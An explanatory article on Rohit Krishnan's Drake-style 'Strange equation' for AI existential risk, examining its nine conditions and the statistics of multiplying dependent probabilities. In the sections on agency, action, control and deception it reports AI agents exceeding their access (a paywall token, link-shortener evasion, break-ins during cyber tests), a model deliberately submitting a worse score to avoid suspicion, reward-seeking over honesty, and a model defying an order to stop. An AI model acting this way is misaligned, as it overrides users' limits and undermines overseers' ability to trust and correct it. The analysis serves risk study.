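# The Strange equation, Rohit Krishnan's Drake-style estimate of AI existential risk

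## What is the Strange equation, and where did it come from?

The Strange equation is a formula for estimating the probability that artificial intelligence becomes a threat to humanity. Rohit Krishnan proposed it in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, an essay on Strange Loop Canon, and modelled it on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The Strange equation multiplies together the probabilities of nine conditions that Krishnan thinks must all hold for an AI system to threaten humanity.

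The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The fear is that such a system could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who debate this risk often state it as a single probability, which they call P(doom). A single number doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so Krishnan wanted to set out the parts of the estimate.

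### Krishnan and the essay

Krishnan is an engineer and economist who ran a hedge fund and worked as a venture capitalist before joining the software company bodo.ai, according to his Freethink contributor profile, *Rohit Krishnan*. He writes Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter on technology, finance and culture. In its end-of-2023 review, *State of the Canon*, he counted 167 essays in three years, just under 10,000 readers and a book on AI, *Building God*. He came to AI risk as a generalist and says he had read "a decent chunk" of its literature.

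The essay appears to date from December 2022, though people often place it in 2023. Krishnan treats several events from around that time as news. He writes about the first attempts to trick ChatGPT into answering questions it should refuse, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He presents RT-1, a Google model for controlling robots, as a possible first step towards AI that engages with the physical world, and Google announced RT-1 in mid-December. He also jokes about a *Simpsons* scene starring Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in November. When Krishnan discusses what AI "today" can and cannot do, he is therefore describing systems four years older than those of late 2026.

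Krishnan states his bias near the start: he had not found the worry about AI very persuasive. The mere possibility of danger seemed to him too little to go on, and the advice to make AI safer seemed empty while nobody knew how. He compared AI to social media, whose harms, he thought, nobody could have solved before it existed. Still, many intelligent people were alarmed, and he wanted to check whether they had a point or had merely fallen for an absorbing puzzle. He pointed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the best statements of their case. He summarized it as the claim that people lose the ability to control machines as the machines grow more capable, and that the machines may not value what people value.

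Krishnan found it hard to see how to examine such a claim. Stories in which an AI sets off every nuclear bomb or designs a pathogen assume a very sophisticated machine, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether such a machine will exist. Studying its behaviour in advance felt to him like "an anthropology for a species that doesn't exist yet". He therefore looked for an earlier attempt to estimate something nobody had observed, and found one in the search for extraterrestrial life.

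### The Drake equation

The astrophysicist Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961. In its usual form it reads

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

where N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that people could detect. R\* is the rate at which stars form, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the average number of habitable planets around each star that has any. Life arises on a fraction f<sub>l</sub> of those habitable planets, intelligence on a fraction f<sub>i</sub> of the planets with life, and a detectable technology on a fraction f<sub>c</sub> of the planets with intelligence. L is the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

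Drake came up with his equation while planning a meeting on detecting extraterrestrial life. A few days beforehand, he realised the meeting needed an agenda, so he listed, as topics for discussion, everything one would need to know to judge how hard detection would be. He then noticed that multiplying the items gave a number.

The Drake equation's result deserves little trust because it depends on how long civilisations last. Suppose the first six factors multiply out to one new detectable civilisation every hundred years. The galaxy then holds 100 of them at any time if they last 10,000 years, and 10,000 if they last a million. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth, and NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe* lists this lifespan, L, among the factors scientists can still only guess at.

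The list has nonetheless proved useful, because it separates what astronomers can measure from what they cannot. Observations by the Kepler space telescope and other searches have shown that roughly a fifth of stars have planets in the zone where temperatures could support life. Two astronomers, Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan, used that result to calculate how unlikely technological life would have to be for humanity to be the only technological species in the history of the observable universe. They dropped L by asking whether another such species had *ever* arisen, and merged the remaining biological unknowns into one factor. NASA reports that this factor would have to be less than about one chance in 10<sup>22</sup> for each habitable planet. Frank and Sullivan did not estimate its actual value.

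Krishnan adopted this use of the equation. He said his aim was to get a sense of the inputs in order to think better, and he quoted a passage, apparently by ChatGPT, that describes the Drake equation as a way to organise thinking about extraterrestrial life, not a scientific equation in the traditional sense. The figures he put into his own equation gave a total well below most other estimates, but he introduced them with a joke about wonkish essays needing made-up numbers and invited readers to substitute their own. The first dozen responses were still all about the calculations, by his account in Strange Loop Canon.

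The analogy with Drake's equation is looser than the shared form suggests. Drake's fractions are frequencies across billions of stars, so a telescope can in principle measure some of them, as Kepler did. Krishnan's nine probabilities are degrees of belief about a technology with a single history, so nobody can check them by counting how often AI turned out badly. He considered opening a separate question for each condition on Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, but had not found the time. Pooled forecasts would have been an improvement on one person's guesses, but they would still not have been measurements.

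A reader commenting under the essay raised another difference. The probability that people fail to control an AI depends on what they do, including how they respond to estimates like this one, whereas the fraction of stars with planets doesn't depend on what astronomers think. The commenter added that the growth of AI would enlarge the problem under every heading, but also humanity's ability to solve it. This seems right, and it means that any figure entered in the Strange equation includes a forecast of human effort, even if the person entering it hasn't thought about that.

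### The formula

Krishnan writes the equation as

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

"Scary AI" is the probability of an AI that meets all nine conditions. Each letter on the right side of the equation is the probability of one condition.

| Letter | Condition | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| I | Real intelligence | The system behaves as if it were truly intelligent |
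| A1 | Agentic | It has its own goals and acts of its own accord |
| A2 | Able to act in the world | It acts successfully, which takes an accurate picture of the world |
| U1 | Uncontrollable | People cannot reliably predict or restrain its actions |
| U2 | Unique | It has no competitors of its own kind |
| A3 | Alien morality | Its conduct departs from what people would recognise as fair and in their interest |
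| S | Self-improving | It can make itself more capable |
| D | Deceptive | It can successfully deceive people |
| F | Fast | It develops too quickly for people to test and correct it |

Drake's equation produces a count, which can be any size, while Krishnan's produces a probability, which lies between 0 and 1. His argument is conjunctive, meaning that the outcome requires all nine conditions to hold, and its probability is the probability that they all do. If any one condition is impossible, the whole product is zero.

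The formula contains no date, though Krishnan notes that most of the variables could be functions of time. Two people who agree entirely about AI could enter different numbers because one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the next century, since a condition that is unlikely to hold by 2030 may be very likely to hold by 2100. Krishnan asks whether people will *eventually* see an AI that is smarter than they are, improves itself quickly and has a sufficiently different morality. He answers "Probably", but adds that nobody can prove otherwise and that the error bars are enormous.

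### When probabilities may be multiplied

Whether a product of this kind gives the right answer depends on how the conditions bear on one another. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A holds. Two conditions are independent when learning that one holds does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) is the same as P(B). The probability that both hold is always

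P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and independence is what allows P(B) to stand in for P(B | A).

If two of Krishnan's conditions, that advanced AI is uncontrollable and that it is deceptive, are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the correct probability that both hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is uncontrollable in 50 of 100 equally likely futures and deceptive in 40. Independence means deception is equally common whether or not AI is controllable, so it occurs in 20 of the 50 uncontrollable futures and 20 of the other 50. Both conditions therefore hold in 20 of the 100 futures, which matches 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

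If deception and loss of control tend to go together, AI might be deceptive in 35 of the 50 uncontrollable futures and in only 5 of the other 50. The totals are still 50 and 40, but both conditions now hold in 35 futures, so the correct calculation is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 would give 0.2, little more than half the true figure. Simple multiplication can also overestimate the probability. If AI were deceptive in only 10 of the uncontrollable futures and in 30 of the others, the joint probability would be 0.1, half of what multiplication gives. With these two starting rates, the true answer can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

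In a note added after publication, Krishnan says he assumes the variables are independent, because an AI can be intelligent and have an alien morality, or improve itself without being fast, or deceive without being uncontrollable. These examples show that one condition can hold without another, which is weaker than independence. In the second set of futures above, either loss of control or deception occurs without the other 20 times in 100 (15 times for one and 5 for the other), yet the two are plainly not independent.

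Krishnan gives another defence in the same note. He expects anyone who sets each factor with the others in mind, for instance by asking whether a human-level AI is more likely to be uncontrollable, to adjust the numbers accordingly. Each factor after the first is then a conditional probability, and the product is correct without assuming independence. Drake's equation works this way, since f<sub>i</sub> is defined as a fraction of the planets that already have life. Krishnan's formula can be read with either independent or conditional factors, and readers who fill it in have to choose, because the two readings can require very different numbers.

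### What the exercise did to Krishnan's view

Krishnan says he began the essay firmly believing that AI safety concerns were silly, but that "just enumerating the variables has made me vastly more sympathetic". His conclusions changed less. His estimate of the risk remained low, and he still saw almost no chance of solving the problem except through hands-on work with the tools as people build them. Still, his change in sympathy is some evidence that the list is useful, since writing down what would have to go wrong led a sceptic to find the worry more reasonable.

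Krishnan also writes that AI's development is subject to a huge amount of Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight and means uncertainty that can't be given a meaningful probability. This is in tension with a formula whose inputs are all probabilities, and it is perhaps the best reason to take the list of inputs more seriously than the final estimate.

### Evans's equation and the Manifold market

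When he wrote the essay, Krishnan looked for an AI counterpart to the Drake equation and found none. After publishing, he learned that the novelist and technology journalist Jon Evans had offered one a couple of months earlier, in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7* (2022). In that chapter, "The Inferno of the Nerds", Evans asks what the fabled existential risk from AI really is, and whether other AI risks deserve more worry. The chapter is part of a seven-part history that traces cryptocurrency, effective altruism and the AI risk debate back to an obscure 1990s mailing list. Evans (2023) later collected the series in *Extropia's Children Redux*.

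Evans chose different parameters. Krishnan thought the two equations were similar enough to make him confident that neither writer was "totally wrong", and different enough that people should read both. But the similarity is only weak evidence that multiplying a list of conditions is the right way to treat the problem, because both men were writing about the same debate in the same months and borrowed the same template from astronomy.

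The coincidence prompted a user of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events, to open a market on which "Scary AI Equation" would become the best-known counterpart to Drake's. The user proposed to settle it using any available evidence of popularity, such as search trends and citations, and renamed Krishnan's formula the "Krishnan Equation" because equations are usually named after their inventors. Traders gave Krishnan's equation an 8% chance, Evans's 6% and some other equation 15%. They put 70% on no equation becoming established.

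One commenter on Manifold Markets called both essays "terrible", saying that they include some conditions that a catastrophe would not require and set the probabilities too low. The commenter preferred the breakdown in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which also multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions, and suggested that it might count as the "other equation" in the market.

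## What are the nine conditions, and which do today's AI systems meet?

Krishnan wrote about the AI systems of December 2022, when most of his conditions described machines that nobody had built. By late 2026, AI systems largely meet two of them, real intelligence and the ability to act in the world. They meet another five in part: agency, uncontrollability, self-improvement, deception and fast development. Uniqueness is the furthest from being met, because several companies have comparable models. Alien morality is hard to judge because Krishnan's definition doesn't make clear which conduct would count. The equation is about future systems, so a condition that today's systems don't meet may still deserve a high probability.

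### Real intelligence

Krishnan thinks intelligence is hard to define but easy to recognise, so he only requires a system to behave as if it were intelligent. He gives no separate argument for including this condition, presumably because the disasters people describe all assume a very capable machine.

Krishnan's evidence that machines could reach human intelligence is about the brain's computing power. Strange Loop Canon gives two estimates of it, one of about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations per second and the other between 0.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 33.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The second is based on how quickly signals travel around the brain's network, converted into calculations per second using the conversion rate found in a few computers. The first estimate is about 300,000 times the top of the second range, so the two can't support much. Krishnan advises "a pile of salt" and concludes only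 that computers may not be far from the brain in raw capacity. He adds that capacity would not be enough, because human intelligence also draws on knowledge distilled over a very long evolution.

People can now test the behaviour directly. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model's successor, Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

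The same models do less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. The two leading models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

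Today's AI systems largely meet this condition by Krishnan's behavioural test, but his belief that people would know real intelligence when they saw it has held up less well. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Fable 5.2 both "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI", meaning it is far better at some things than at others. Anyone who estimates I has to decide whether such a system counts as real intelligence.

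### Agency

A system without goals of its own does nothing until someone asks, and Krishnan called the ChatGPT of 2022 "entirely reactive". Human motivation came from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and he saw nothing like it in AI. Some argue that a capable enough system would develop motivations from whatever goal its makers gave it, but he thought this was conjectural. He also wrote that a very intelligent entity without any autonomy might be impossible. If so, the conditions are not all independent, as he assumes they are.

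Companies now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks using a browser and other software, and these agents do sometimes act without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
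- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

In one case, Claude was trying to get vote counts from the US state of Georgia, which are public but normally sold for a fee. Without human authorisation, it requested a token that let it query the dashboard holding them, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*.

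In these cases, people set the task and Claude chose how to carry it out. Most evidence of models choosing their own goals comes from simulations. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The experimenters designed those scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

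Today's AI systems therefore meet the agency condition in part. It is also unclear what would count as a model's "own" goal. A workable test might be whether the system keeps pursuing a goal after the people in charge tell it to stop. The goal could still have come from outside the system, since people's own goals came from evolution.

### Ability to act in the world

An AI can do little harm if its actions fail, however clever it is. Krishnan thinks successful action needs an accurate picture of the world, which the systems of 2022 often lacked. They made basic mistakes about history, geography, physics and causality. He expected robots to fix this, since a robot that catches a ball must have learned some physics. He called self-driving cars the best example so far, and cited a 97% success rate for RT-1, Google's robot model.

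AI systems have since become effective in the world through software, without bodies. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity tests gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models included Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

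These incidents suggest that Krishnan tied action too closely to an accurate picture of the world. The models broke in despite misunderstanding their situation, and the misunderstanding was part of what made them dangerous. Correcting it might not have stopped them. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

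Today's AI systems therefore largely meet this condition for digital action. The incidents are not evidence about physical action, and Krishnan doesn't say whether digital action alone would be enough. It probably should be, because so much of the economy runs on computers.

### Uncontrollability

Under this heading Krishnan discusses three different problems: programs too complex for anyone to predict, chatbots that users can trick into breaking their rules, and systems that their makers cannot restrain. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to hotwire a car, for example, is controlling it, though not in the way its developer wanted.

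Krishnan's main example, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, is an experiment in which the safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train a model to write stories without violent scenes, but violence kept getting through. Krishnan first treats this as proof that no sufficiently capable AI can be controllable, then says it's unclear whether that is true. He is surer that any reason to fear AI has to include loss of control. Society already contains people nobody controls, such as terrorists, and they do limited damage because few people want to do mass harm and fewer are able to. He also doubts that control is the right aim for a very intelligent system. He would rather it had morals, so that it would not *want* to do harm.

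The clearest recent evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. The newer model was therefore harder to control than the older one, as Krishnan's first reaction to the Redwood experiment would predict, although a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

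OpenAI responded by withholding the model. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after Claude took unauthorised actions on real websites. Developers can therefore still control their systems by withholding them or cutting off their access, but they are less able to make a running system follow its instructions. Whether that counts as "uncontrollable" depends on which of Krishnan's problems one has in mind, so "met in part" seems the fairest summary.

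### Uniqueness

A unique AI has no competitors of its own kind. Krishnan notes that humanity is unique but no single human is, "and that's been our salvation", because rivals hold each other in check. He thinks competition between agents has historically come closest to providing a smooth path forward. He mentions that several advanced AIs might coordinate, but considers this mainly "speculative fantasy".

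No company has had a long lead recently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The leaders are also close together, and they lead in different things. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

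| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Hong notes that by November 2026 the same two companies' newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, held the top two places on the index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on professional tasks and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

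The uniqueness condition is therefore not met, at least among models that outsiders can test. A company could have an unreleased model far ahead of its rivals' models, and these rankings would not show it.

The meaning of "its own kind" is less clear. Many copies of a popular model run at once and share whatever goals their training produced, so they might not compete in the way Krishnan relies on. The evidence on coordination is mixed. In the cybersecurity incidents, each Claude model worked alone and, as Anthropic notes, never tried to coordinate with other agents. But the behaviours in the simulated case studies included protecting another model, a small step towards the cooperation Krishnan thought fantastical.

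### Alien morality

Krishnan considers an AI's morality human enough if the AI does things "conceivably in the interest of humans", and in a way that people would call fair. He thinks such an AI would be no threat even if nobody could control it, because laws and a shared sense of right and wrong are also what keep people from destroying one another.

Krishnan saw signs of an alien morality in the chatbots of 2022. ChatGPT would refuse a dangerous request, then grant it when it was rephrased in an odd style of speech or a simple code, a mistake no person would make. He also considered the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human values are fragile because leaving out even a small part of them leads somewhere very strange. Krishnan found this plausible but not conclusive. People train the AI, supply its data and help define its goals, and he thought it would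 be odd if none of that made it care about them.

An experiment by researchers at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI bears directly on that hope. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other copy's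 documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference shifted the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The models also sided increasingly with the grader across 14 coding evaluations as training went on. This weakens Krishnan's argument, because people ran every part of the training and still produced a system that put the score ahead of their wishes. It also gives some support to an idea he had called conjectural, that a system's motivations grow out of the goal it is trained on. The experiment doesn't show how OpenAI's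 released models behave, because those have had safety training. The behaviour is also not obviously alien, since human students write what they think an examiner wants to read.

A second case shows that Krishnan's definition is hard to apply. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop. Claude instead helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Many people would call that fair and in the interest of humans, so by Krishnan's standard Claude's morality was not alien. Krishnan hoped AI would act on its conscience in place of being controlled, but Anthropic called what Claude did "clear misaligned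 behaviour". Nobody can check whether this condition holds until someone specifies whose sense of fairness to use.

### Self-improvement

Krishnan explains this condition by comparing AI to supervillains. People don't worry much about supervillains because one person can only do so much, and studying harder brings diminishing returns. But an AI with enough resources could keep getting better at almost everything. He thinks a system that met all the earlier conditions but couldn't improve itself would "probably" still be safe. As early signs of self-improvement, he mentions AI tools that help train other AI, and AI contributions to coding and protein-folding research.

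This has become much more common since. Models write most of the leading developers' code, and developers also use them to examine other models. Anthropic says it searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work for further security incidents, and that Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. Kan and colleagues include "recursive self-improvement" among the 11 fields in their benchmark, alongside law and chip design, which suggests that the industry now sees it as work that should be measured.

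But people still make many of the decisions, and there is some evidence that they need to. Epoch's office tasks include planning research projects, and none of the models Hong tested met the standard for an employee.

Krishnan's wording leaves open whether any of this counts as *self*-improvement. The term could mean that an AI rewrites itself while running, which today's systems mostly don't do. It could also mean that an AI helps a company build its successor, which might not share its goals. Krishnan's own examples are of this second kind, and in that sense today's systems partly meet the condition and are coming closer to meeting it fully.

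### Deception

Krishnan argues that if an AI could not deceive people, they would see its bad intentions and switch it off. His evidence that AI can deceive is a Meta system that learned to bluff in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and shifting alliances. People disputed whether this was real lying or something the programmers had put in, but Krishnan thought it mattered more that the system fooled its opponents.

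He also describes a problem posed by the researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through cameras. The AI can satisfy them by protecting the diamond or by tampering with the cameras so the diamond appears to be there. The footage looks the same either way, so training the AI on it can't teach the AI to prefer protecting the diamond. People need a way to get the AI to reveal what it knows, which the researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Krishnan saw some promise in early work that looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity.

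Deception now appears in tests of leading models. According to Ray, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra showed levels of deception that OpenAI regarded as high. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic document about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the four cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

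Krishnan's condition is that the AI deceives people *successfully*, which is unusually hard to check because the only known cases are those that somebody caught. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it doesn't reveal everything. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%, so in some cases they acted to please it without writing about it. It seems safe to say that models can deceive and sometimes try to, but how often they succeed is unknown.

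### Fast development

The last condition is about how fast the AI develops. Krishnan thought even a deceitful, self-improving AI might be safe if it developed slowly enough for people to test and correct it. He was fairly sure that AI progress was accelerating, but not that the acceleration could continue without a large fall in energy use. He worried about a loop in which an AI gets smarter, uses that intelligence to get smarter still, and becomes unstoppable before anyone has worked out the first few terms of his equation.

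Progress has been quick. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, compared with less than 10% for an earlier Anthropic model at the start of 2026. Companies are also releasing models more often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, noted that Google was still speeding up its releases. But Krishnan's condition compares the speed of AI with the speed of human correction, and he gives no threshold for when AI has outpaced correction.

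The record on that comparison is mixed. OpenAI's tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Anthropic was slower to find one of its four cybersecurity incidents, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company's first search missed it, and Anthropic identified it only in August. By then the newer Mythos 5 had also broken into a real system.

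## What total does the equation give, and is the multiplication sound?

In his Strange Loop Canon essay, Krishnan put his nine probabilities in an image, which text copies leave out, and nobody seems to have repeated them since. In the text he writes only that the total is "much lower than most other estimates", naming Metaculus forecasts and Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5% and later raised that to more than 10%, so Krishnan's total was probably below 5%.

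Krishnan could have thought each of the nine conditions more likely than not and still ended up with a low total. Nine factors of 72% multiply to about 5%, and nine factors of 60% multiply to about 1%.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the natural comparison because it also multiplies a series of probabilities and gives reasons for each. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

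| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
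| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He put little weight on the exact result. Using low estimates throughout gave him a total of about 1%, and using high estimates gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Krishnan's total may therefore fall within Carlsmith's range of uncertainty, even though they describe the risk very differently.

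Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is explicitly conditional on the premises before it. For instance, he gives the trillion-dollar damage a 65% probability assuming that safe systems are much harder to build and that companies have strong reasons to build *something*. Without those assumptions, his figure would have been lower.

### How the number of factors drives the total

Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions gives a small total even when each condition looks likely. The table shows the product when every factor has the same value.

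| Each factor | Three factors | Six factors | Nine factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

For nine factors to give a total of 50%, each has to be about 93%. Few people are comfortable being that sure of even one claim about future technology, let alone nine. Multiplying probabilities can give very low answers to other questions about AI too. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of many steps they considered necessary for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

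A low total may still be correct, because some outcomes require many things to happen and so have a small probability. The total could also be low merely because the author divided the problem into many steps. Carlsmith worried about this and rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

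A survey by Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, supposing that someone invents AGI, and also for the probability of the catastrophe itself.

| | Asked directly | Product of the six average answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

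Dividing the question into steps lowered the answer by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. This modest effect might be larger with nine steps, or among people who hadn't answered both kinds of question in one sitting and so had less chance to make their answers agree.

### What dependence does to the answer

Dependence between the conditions can affect the total far more than the number of conditions does. Suppose our world is equally likely to be "easy" or "hard." In an easy world, very capable AI is easy to build and each of Krishnan's nine conditions has a 90% chance of holding. In a hard world, each has a 10% chance. The conditions are independent within each kind of world, but nobody knows which kind ours is.

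Each condition then has a 50% chance overall. Anyone who treats the nine as independent will multiply nine halves and get 0.2%. The correct answer is 19%:

0.5 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.19

Nearly all of the correct total probability comes from the easy worlds, where all nine conditions hold 39% of the time. This total is about a hundred times the total from treating the conditions as independent, although both calculations start from the same nine probabilities.

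Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same 19%. The first condition has a 50% chance. If it holds, the world is 90% likely to be an easy one, and the chance of the next condition rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The chance of the third is 89%, and from the fourth onwards it is almost 90%. These factors are the right ones, though anyone who listed them without explanation would look reckless.

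Krishnan's conditions probably depend on one another in roughly this way. Deceiving people, improving oneself and acting successfully in the world all take ability, so a system that is very good at one is likely to be good at the others. The case for dependence is weaker for an alien morality, which has less to do with ability.

Krishnan concedes part of this, writing, "At the extremes all correlations go to 1". He calls this a major lesson from finance, where investments that normally move separately can all fall together in a crash. If the nine conditions held or failed together as far as their probabilities allowed, the chance of all nine would equal the smallest of the nine probabilities, so nine conditions at 50% each would give 50%.

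Krishnan deals with the problem of correlation by limiting the equation to AI that is "smart enough", as opposed to a godlike machine that can invent warp drives and time travel. Leaving out that extreme is reasonable, but it doesn't make the probabilities independent in the remaining cases. Correlations that reach 1 at the extreme presumably rise as AI gets more capable, and the systems people fear are well toward that extreme.

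### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of 2%.

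Trump had passed four of the stages when Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky worked out that the markets must have been putting something like 90% on one remaining stage and 80% on the other, and either number would have sounded overconfident beforehand.

The gap between 25% and 74% shows how far the later stages depended on the earlier ones, so it is better evidence that 2% was too low than Trump's victory, which could have been just an unlikely event. Silver also raised his estimate, to about 5% within a month, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), and to 12 or 13% by early January, according to Fortune (2016). In a self-criticism published that May and quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he called 2% too low and said that 10% or 15% would have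 been entirely appropriate. Six stages at 71% each would have given him 12.5%, so a moderate error at each stage had become a very large one in the total.

Yudkowsky traces the fallacy partly to people forgetting to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones. He thinks even people who remember tend to adjust them too little, because imagining a surprise changes one's beliefs less than living through it. People also prefer to assign middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to keep listing. He adds that there may be other routes to the outcome, which is a separate objection to Krishnan's equation.

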